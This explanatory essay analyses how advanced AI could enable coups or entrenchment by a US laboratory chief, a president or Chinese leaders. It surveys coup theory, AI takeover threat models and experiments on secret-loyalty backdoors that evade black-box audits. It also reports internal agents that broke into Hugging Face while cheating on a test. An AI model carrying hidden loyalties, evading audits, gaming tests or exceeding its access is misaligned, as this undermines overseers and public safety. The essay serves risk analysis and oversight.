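# How AI could enable a seizure of power in the United States and in China

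## What a seizure of power requires and what AI changes

People seize power when they take control of a state without a lawful claim to it, or keep control after their lawful claim has ended. They have always needed helpers, above all soldiers and police officers who carry out their orders or at least stand aside. Several researchers now argue that artificial intelligence could remove much of that need, because nobody has to win over a machine that does the work of a soldier, an official or an engineer. The question matters most for the United States and China, which lead in AI.

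### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, usually by taking control of armed force or preventing its use. In Niger in July 2023, for example, the commander of the Presidential Guard, General Abdourahamane Tiani, deposed President Mohamed Bazoum, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). Political scientists who count coups often use a narrower definition. Powell and Thyne's worldwide dataset, which begins in 1950, includes only attempts to unseat the sitting executive "by the military or other elites within the state apparatus", and counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne (2011) note that other scholars also include attempts by civilian groups and even mercenaries. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the head of a private AI company who overthrew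 a government would not have carried out a coup, yet writers on AI and coups treat company heads as among the most likely plotters.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office unlawfully removes the limits on their own power. Guatemala's President Jorge Serrano Elías attempted one by dissolving Congress in 1993 (25 May to 5 June, according to Wikipedia's *Self coup*). *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. It distinguishes them from slower takeovers because they are sudden and illegal.

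Entrenchment is the slower kind, in which an incumbent makes their hold on power harder to end, with no single moment of seizure. Mali's military rulers banned political parties in 2025 and gave their leader a renewable five-year term without elections. The line between entrenchment and a sudden seizure can be blurry. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, gives Venezuela as his main example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades and most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but it is hard to name the day its democracy ended. The dataset *Incumbent takeovers*, which treats leaders' expansions of their own power as a single category, lists 495 of them in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

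### Why plotters have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers, civil servants, and people whose work generates tax revenue. A ruler who loses enough of them can no longer rule. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which officers who had taken power in a coup later handed it back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread.

Plotters depend most on soldiers' cooperation during the coup itself. Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) points out that troops often have little idea what they are doing or why. Conscripts may hesitate if ordered to fire on a crowd, especially if they doubt that the coup will succeed. Some plotters do have men ready to shoot, as in Iraq in 1958 and Chile in 1973, but most cannot count on it.

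The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory on that doubt in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

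An officer who hears that a coup has begun wants to avoid both a bloodbath and ending up on the losing side, so his choice depends on what he thinks other officers will do. Normally everyone expects everyone else to defend the government, so even officers who hate it do their jobs, which confirms the expectation. The plotters have to make officers expect each other to back the coup instead, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. The plotters seize the main broadcaster, announce that the senior commanders are with them, and occupy a few well-known buildings to make the claim credible. Officers who then hear no objection take the silence for support. Plotters can also call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone there has already agreed, and wait while nobody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the other nine tenths prefer the old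 government, because no one in the majority knows that the rest share the preference.

Singh tested the theory using a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and close studies of seven attempts in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book by the historian Orbach (2017), reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. In the Soviet case, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his camp spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. Singh also found that coups by senior generals succeed more often, because generals have more control over what other officers hear.

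Orbach accepts the core of this argument but disputes its conclusions that ideology does not matter and that civilians hardly matter. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel junior officers held much of the city centre and some undecided commanders were leaning their way, until the emperor ordered his generals to put the revolt down. After that, nobody with influence could back the rebels. In Germany in July 1944, the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them were persuasive only while Hitler might be dead. These cases seem to qualify Singh's argument rather than refute it, because they suggest that what soldiers hold sacred limits what anyone can make them expect of each other.

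The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder to explain with Singh's theory. The plotters took a major television station and broadcast to the nation, much as they should under the theory, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that controlling a single broadcaster is no longer enough in a country with many channels. Singh called the attempt a textbook failure, according to WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) add that midlevel officers led it, and that nobody can know how it would have gone under senior commanders.

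The attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 had some of the same weaknesses. Mutineers attacked the presidential palace, the airport and state television, which went off the air for a little over an hour (allAfrica, *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*, 2026). Most of them seem to have been young soldiers from the front line, and their exact aims are unclear. The Presidential Guard, with help from Russia's Africa Corps, retook the air base by early evening.

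### Three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the main study of how AI could change this. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack. It identifies three risk factors.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or a few, above the law or the institution it serves. Human staff can refuse, delay or leak, and a ruler who replaces them with obedient systems removes those checks. Singular loyalty could arise without a plot. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and has an ordinary reason to want military systems to follow orders. A developer under pressure might then train a system to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority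 when they conflict. The omission would go unnoticed until somebody gave an illegal order. War, or the fear of it, would leave less time to find such gaps.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than the institution that uses it. "AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, argues that an executive at an AI company is best placed to create one. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could instruct them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until one of them ran military equipment. No human engineer would need to know, and an army that tested only the finished system would be checking years too late. The paper describes such deception as still basic and easy to discover at the time. It predicts that methods of hiding and detecting secret loyalties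 will both improve, but not which will improve faster.

Exclusive access means that a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Within each company, management could restrict the most dangerous models to a small group, while automation replaced the researchers who once needed to use them. Exclusive access can matter before any army or ministry has adopted AI. It also strengthens the other two factors, since a leader with far better models can use their advice to get loyal systems adopted, or hide a system's loyalty from auditors with weaker models.

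People disagree about how far access will narrow. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the danger as serious but lists ways power could stay spread out: AI that improves AI may speed up progress only briefly, so that laggards catch up, or competition may keep strong models available to ordinary customers.

### Four ways of using military AI

Forethought's most novel scenarios involve machines that fully replace human soldiers. In the simplest, a flawed command structure makes the machines put one person's orders above everything else, and that person orders a coup. In another, the machines pass every test but secretly obey someone, most likely a person at the company that supplied their AI models.

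A third possibility is hacking. An attacker with a large lead in cyber skills could disable some of an army's autonomous systems and take control of others. Doing this to enough of them at once sounds implausible, but it would be less so if AI from a single company had designed most of the equipment in a hurry, because much of it would share the same software and flaws.

The last route is to build up a force quickly and in secret. Private armies have been impossible to hide because they take many people and a long time to build. A group whose AI could design weapons and run factories without human workers might need neither. A head of state could abuse procurement to assemble a personal guard, and a company that owned a large robot industry could convert it to weapons production when the government moved against it.

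The first three routes work only if the state's own armed forces have already deployed autonomous systems widely, though a coup would not require a fully automated army. A few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest of the army stayed out.

All four routes need more advanced AI than exists today, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also found in April 2025. The main gap is still that no army has machines that can replace its soldiers in every role. The other requirements differ by route. Making machines obey one commander requires no new capability, so the flawed command structure would be possible as soon as such machines exist. Hacking depends on software skill, which has been improving quickly. The three researchers noted that armies were already vulnerable but lacked enough autonomous equipment for a break-in to be decisive. Secret loyalties need both the machines and much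 better concealment than researchers had seen in 2025. The secret build-up requires the most, because it needs both automated weapons research and automated manufacturing.

AI could assist an older kind of coup much sooner. If most officers came to rely on one AI adviser, plotters could hack it and make it tell all the officers at once that the army supports the coup. This would work like the radio broadcast Singh describes, but it would reach each officer privately, through a source he already trusts. A sitting leader could also use cheap AI labour to enforce laws selectively against opponents, where a shortage of staff had prevented it. Selective enforcement depends least on future technology, and it is more useful for entrenching a leader than for staging a coup.

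### The arithmetic of a chain of orders

Suppose an unlawful order must pass through ten people, each with a 90% chance of complying. If their choices are independent, the order gets through about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), even though each person is only a little reluctant. Automation looks dangerous because it removes people from the chain. If it removed eight of the ten, the order would get through 81% of the time (0.9²).

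The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but in Singh's theory each person's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. Suppose the officers share the same expectations. Nine times in ten they believe that the coup will succeed, and each complies with probability 0.98. One time in ten they believe that it will fail, and each complies with probability 0.18. The average probability of compliance is still 0.9, but the order now gets through ten people 74% of the time and through two people 87% of the time. If they all always acted alike, the order would get through a chain of any length 90% of the time.

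For a given average willingness, assuming that people decide independently makes a long human chain look safer than it is and exaggerates the gain from shortening it. The assumption would have the opposite effect only if one officer's compliance made the next less likely to comply, which is not how coups usually go. The error is largest where willingness is low. With an average of 0.1, ten independent people would all pass the order on once in ten billion attempts, while ten people who move together would do so once in ten. The calculation also assumes that everyone must act, but Davidson argues that a tenth may be enough if the rest do nothing.

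Robots that run the same model are an extreme case of coordinated action. A thousand copies with the same training will tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so their response is close to a single decision that the developer made in advance. This is an inference that no experiment on armed forces has tested. A plotter who controls the robots does not need to convince them that others will join the coup. But if the developer has reliably trained them to refuse unlawful orders, a radio announcement that the coup has succeeded will not change their response, and they may be a firmer obstacle than human officers who are unsure what their colleagues will do.

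### Who owns the laboratories and who commands the force

In the United States, private companies own the frontier laboratories, which train the most capable AI models. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, Alphabet's Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces, and the president also heads the executive branch, which includes federal police agencies such as the FBI. Governors command the state police, and the National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. Cities and elected county sheriffs run most other police forces. A president who wanted to seize power would have to get AI models from companies, while a laboratory chief would start with models but no troops.

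China's leading AI laboratories also belong mostly to companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the start-up DeepSeek, though the Communist Party has organisations inside large private firms and state funds hold shares in some AI developers. The People's Liberation Army is the party's army. Both it and the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that handles unrest, answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The Ministry of Public Security directs the ordinary police under the cabinet and the party's leadership. Xi is also the party's general secretary, so he holds formal command over both soldiers and police to a degree that no American official does.

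## The route through a private AI laboratory in the United States

The head of an American laboratory commands no soldiers, so a seizure of power would have to start with the laboratory's models. Forethought describes a route that begins with automated research that few employees see, continues with exclusive access to models and secret loyalties built into them, and ends with control of armed force. In December 2026 AI does a growing share of laboratory research, and companies use their strongest models before anyone else can. Researchers have created secret loyalties only in small experimental models, and armed forces still lack the machines that the last step would require.

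### How much of the research AI does

The laboratories publish figures on their own automation. Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code by early 2025, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Anthropic has since adopted a more demanding measure. Its Claude models led 26% of its AI research under human supervision in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to its September post on the pace of AI development. OpenAI announced the same month that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

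Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic's ratings came from its own models. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to report fast progress. Outside checks have covered a different question. In May, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that automated research with Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model carried very little risk of catastrophe (METR 2026). The review gives little evidence of how much of the work AI does.

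How much of the research AI does matters less to a plotter than who still sees the work. If Claude leads a quarter of the research under supervision, people still assign the tasks and read the results. A plotter would need to run a complete training project, from the choice of data to the final tests, without any sceptical employee looking at it. Neither company claims to have automated that much.

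Forethought describes how the remaining resistance could disappear without anyone plotting it. A company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system would then follow unethical instructions that break no law, possibly including one to give the next model a hidden loyalty. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford an obedient workforce of millions or billions of copies, if AI systems by then use computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

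### Models that work inside the company first

Stix and colleagues call it "internal deployment" when only the organisation that built a system uses it. They argued in 2025 that the most capable systems would always exist inside companies first, and that companies might release less over time to protect a lead. They wrote that governance of internal use "appears absent", but admitted that nobody outside could tell how strictly companies checked these systems. They also found that in most of the more than 20 American and European legal texts they read, the word "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. If a regulator or court adopts that reading, existing law may cover more of what laboratories do internally than lawmakers intended.

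In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Government review has a similar gap. In June, the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the scheme does not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

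METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best outside look at internal models so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to stop.

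That finding applies poorly to a coup, because an executive who directs the agents also gives them permission, so the same activity would look like an authorised project. This is an inference from METR's definition, since METR did not study this case. Its published conclusions also don't give the size of the gap between internal and public models, which determines how much advantage exclusive access gives. A lead of a few months over competitors might give an executive better advice and better cyberattacks, but it is very unlikely to give him an army.

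### Can an audit find a hidden loyalty?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first experimental models with a narrow secret loyalty. They used three versions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, all much smaller than frontier models. Each version encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when it was meant to, and at most 2.5% of the time when it was not.

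Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors, using methods that need only conversation with the model. They varied how much the auditor knew beforehand and tried five questioning techniques, collecting 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
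| The circumstances that set off the behaviour | 0% |
| Whom the model served | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

An automated auditing tool did no better at these levels. When given full details of the loyalty, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits before it was trained to be loyal, so a suspicious answer under that kind of pressure is weak evidence of a trained loyalty.

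The results are somewhat less bleak for the laboratory route than they look, because an auditor who worries about a company's leaders has a short list of suspects and can ask about each of them. When the auditor knew whom the model served, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in three to five of every 30 answers from the three main models, and the same techniques produced no false alarms on unmodified models. An auditor who asked about the right person enough times would probably have caught these models. However, a well-resourced company could conceal a loyalty better than two researchers working with small models did.

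Screening the training data worked better than questioning. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they looked. When planted conversations made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the three highest-rated was. These numbers are small, but a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might get past the screening. They did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which have recovered hidden objectives in some earlier experiments by other groups.

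The more promising methods require access to the training data or the model itself. Outsiders can get that access only if the company grants it, and in this scenario the person who decides may be the plotter.

### Employees, boards, rivals and suppliers

Today a secret training project would need the help or silence of engineers, any of whom could refuse or report it. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 suggests that reporting can put their jobs at risk. The company fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that former colleagues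 were afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals weakened this check on secret projects, whatever the reason for them.

The best-known test of an AI company's board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees had more leverage because the company could not run without them. If AI could run a laboratory, its staff would lose that leverage, whether they wanted to support the chief executive or oppose him. Meta's board is an even weaker check on its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the votes that elect it.

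Several American laboratories have models of similar strength, which makes it harder for one of them to overpower everyone else. Rivals can also help governments examine a suspect model. But they see only what a company releases, so they could miss a stronger model that it kept for internal use. Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, so that one compromised model could not control all their systems.

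Cloud companies could act fastest to stop a laboratory's attempt to seize power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, and a supplier that cut them off would stop most of their work within hours. Google, Meta and xAI own large data centres, so they could not be cut off in the same way. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, can refuse to sell more but cannot take back what it has delivered. A cloud company might also not know when to act, because it can see how much computing a customer uses but usually has little idea what a training run is for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large investments in the laboratories they serve, which might make them reluctant to cut off service. None of them has faced a crisis of this kind, so how they would behave is uncertain.

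### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but conceded that there were no standards yet for access or reporting (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). A team from METR followed in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

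| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to an employee's |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Early stage, paid for by Anthropic |
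| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models subvert their controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest training run, and monitoring | Two planned assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Among outside evaluators, METR has the strongest position, at Anthropic. The company cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information remain off limits. METR discloses in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no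 payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models.

OpenAI's terms for embedding assessors from Apollo Research are tighter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though they can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to hide it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo won the right to explain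 publicly what limits it worked under.

Small teams and business ties also weaken outside evaluation. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business at a laboratory should assess it. Even METR, which has no such contract, admitted after its spring exercise that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its judgement calls. It had let companies leave the exercise silently and had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

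The scope of the evaluators' work is especially important for this route. Apollo's brief is to find out whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR's at OpenAI is to find misbehaviour that existing tests missed. A model that secretly served the chief executive would be doing what someone senior at the developer intended, and no published brief explicitly includes that case. The evaluators could still find such a model by chance. METR can sample versions of the model during training, and Apollo will see some training data. Data screening was the method that worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The simplest improvement would be for evaluators also to check for loyalty to the company's own leaders.

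### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and commits the companies to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
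2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. Outside auditors who assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. It could still have an indirect legal effect. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A plaintiff might then cite a broken promise in a suit against a company, but only after the harm has occurred.

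Since the signing, OpenAI has presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic has mentioned the accord alongside its own September pledge. The other signatories made the same promise on audits, but the agreements that have become public are OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The White House was also considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, first met in late October and must report within 120 days of its creation, around the start of February 2027.

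The accord offers little protection against a plot by a company's leadership. The companies run the first two layers and choose the auditors. The fourth layer depends on directors, who may lose a fight with their chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The accord also lists only dangers that models or outside criminals would cause.

### A laboratory has no army

The obvious objection to this route is that the state can stop it. Police can arrest an executive, and soldiers can occupy a data centre or cut its power, while a laboratory has only security guards. Federal and state authorities have also acted against AI companies by lesser means. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them, and California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with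 four firms*. The federal government also put pressure on the industry in 2026 through the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and an export order in June.

Forethought replies that by then a laboratory may supply the systems the state needs to use force. On the weaker of two readings, the state would depend on the laboratory. If ministries, police and armed forces could not function without one company's models, officials would hesitate to shut it down, much as they hesitate to let a large bank fail. This dependence would give the company's executive bargaining power but no troops, and it could arise without secret loyalties or robots.

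In the stronger version, the machines themselves obey the executive, which requires much more. The armed forces would have to deploy autonomous systems on a large scale and rely heavily on one developer. The loyalty would probably have to be built into the model before delivery, because military networks are often closed to outside companies. It would then have to survive testing by the army and by the firms that turn models into military products, such as Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX. Human commanders elsewhere in the force would also have to fail to respond in time.

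The objection currently holds. A laboratory chief who moved against the government in December 2026 would have excellent software but no means of holding a building. The objection weakens if the armed forces automate quickly and buy from one supplier. The government makes both of those choices, so it would have years of warning, which a secret training project would not give it.

An executive could avoid most of these obstacles by working with a president, who commands force but needs a company's models. The models would not need hidden loyalties because they could obey the president openly, and the state would no longer be willing to shut the laboratory down. This is an inference from what each route requires, and it suggests that a laboratory's leaders are more dangerous when they work with a president than when they compete with him.

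## The route through the presidency or a faction inside the US government

Unlike the head of an AI lab, a president commands soldiers and federal police, but cannot be sure that they would carry out an unlawful order. If a president told troops to close Congress, lawyers would have to justify the order, commanders pass it on, and soldiers block the doors. AI could help with such a self-coup by replacing some of these people and monitoring the rest. If the government gained exclusive access to the strongest models, AI could also strengthen the White House against its opponents. The replacement and monitoring could go on legally for years before anyone gave an illegal order, and would look to outsiders much like administrative reform.

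### Officials who delay, leak or refuse

Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see everything they think or do. An official who dislikes an order can work on it slowly, ask for another legal review or tell a journalist. In Nagawa's view, AI is letting politicians see more. Governments now collect more data on their staff, and AI tools can combine records that were once kept in separate systems. An illiberal leader can then find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal.

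Suppose forty officials process similar files, and one takes three times as long on files about the president's opponents. A manager might never notice, but software that compares every file could flag the official within a day and check the dates against messages and phone records. The federal government already holds plenty of data that such software could use. The software could easily be wrong about the motive, since politically sensitive files may simply be harder, but a leader who mainly wants to frighten the staff can tolerate false accusations.

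Monitoring mostly threatens hidden resistance, since an official who refuses openly has nothing left to conceal. But open refusal can end a career, so fewer people choose it. Monitoring would probably also stop officials from privately asking each other whether they would resist. If Singh's account of soldiers also applies to civil servants, losing those conversations would matter a great deal, because people who don't know what their colleagues will do tend to go along. Nagawa wants legislators to update the legal protections for officials' autonomy.

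Replacing officials with AI goes further than using it to watch them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examine what happens when advanced AI takes over decisions in which officials have some leeway. They warn that the state could gain too much surveillance and control, but also that private groups with strong AI could erode the state's authority. It is hard to tell how far federal agencies have already gone in handing decisions to AI. A federal inventory of April 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026), but a "use" can be as minor as a transcription tool.

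*AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that the vision for AI at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal staff in 2025, served to consolidate power more than to benefit the public. It also argues that another administration could put the technology to good use. Automating an agency is therefore weak evidence that a president is planning anything unlawful.

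### Machines that obey the commander-in-chief

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and a court martial can punish them for carrying out a clearly illegal one. Officers swear their oath to the Constitution. A military AI system will not act on such duties unless its developer trains it to. Forethought warns that a developer may never settle whether the system should put the law or the head of state first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also compares AI with soldiers, and argues that a superintelligent system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

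In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services. The clause does not permit illegal orders, but it lets the Pentagon judge what is lawful, and it leaves open what a model should do when a commander gives an order that a court would strike down.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to accept that clause in full, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of who wins when the government and an AI laboratory disagree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded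 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and the company dropped most of them but kept those two.

In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave technical reasons for the company's two limits. He wrote that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also considered the limits essential to its founding purpose. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

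The government's main reason was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said on CNBC that much of the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, who cannot rely on a product whose terms rule out weapons development. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

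The government's position has merit, because a company with a veto over the army would itself hold a dangerous amount of power. Anthropic also has a reasonable concern that if surveillance law is out of date, a promise to do only what is lawful protects citizens less than it seems to.

Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Formal supply chain risk designations followed in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

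| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Retaliation for the company's speech? | Yes | No, a contract dispute |
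| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion remains in force |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

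The appeals court accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the broader statute does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do things "the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump had nominated both judges in the majority. Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush had nominated, dissented. She warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) also criticizes the ruling and suggests that its reasoning could apply to any supplier able to push a software update.

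On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

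The Pentagon failed to get Anthropic to change its terms and did not use the Defense Production Act to force it to. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic lost its defence contracts but went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

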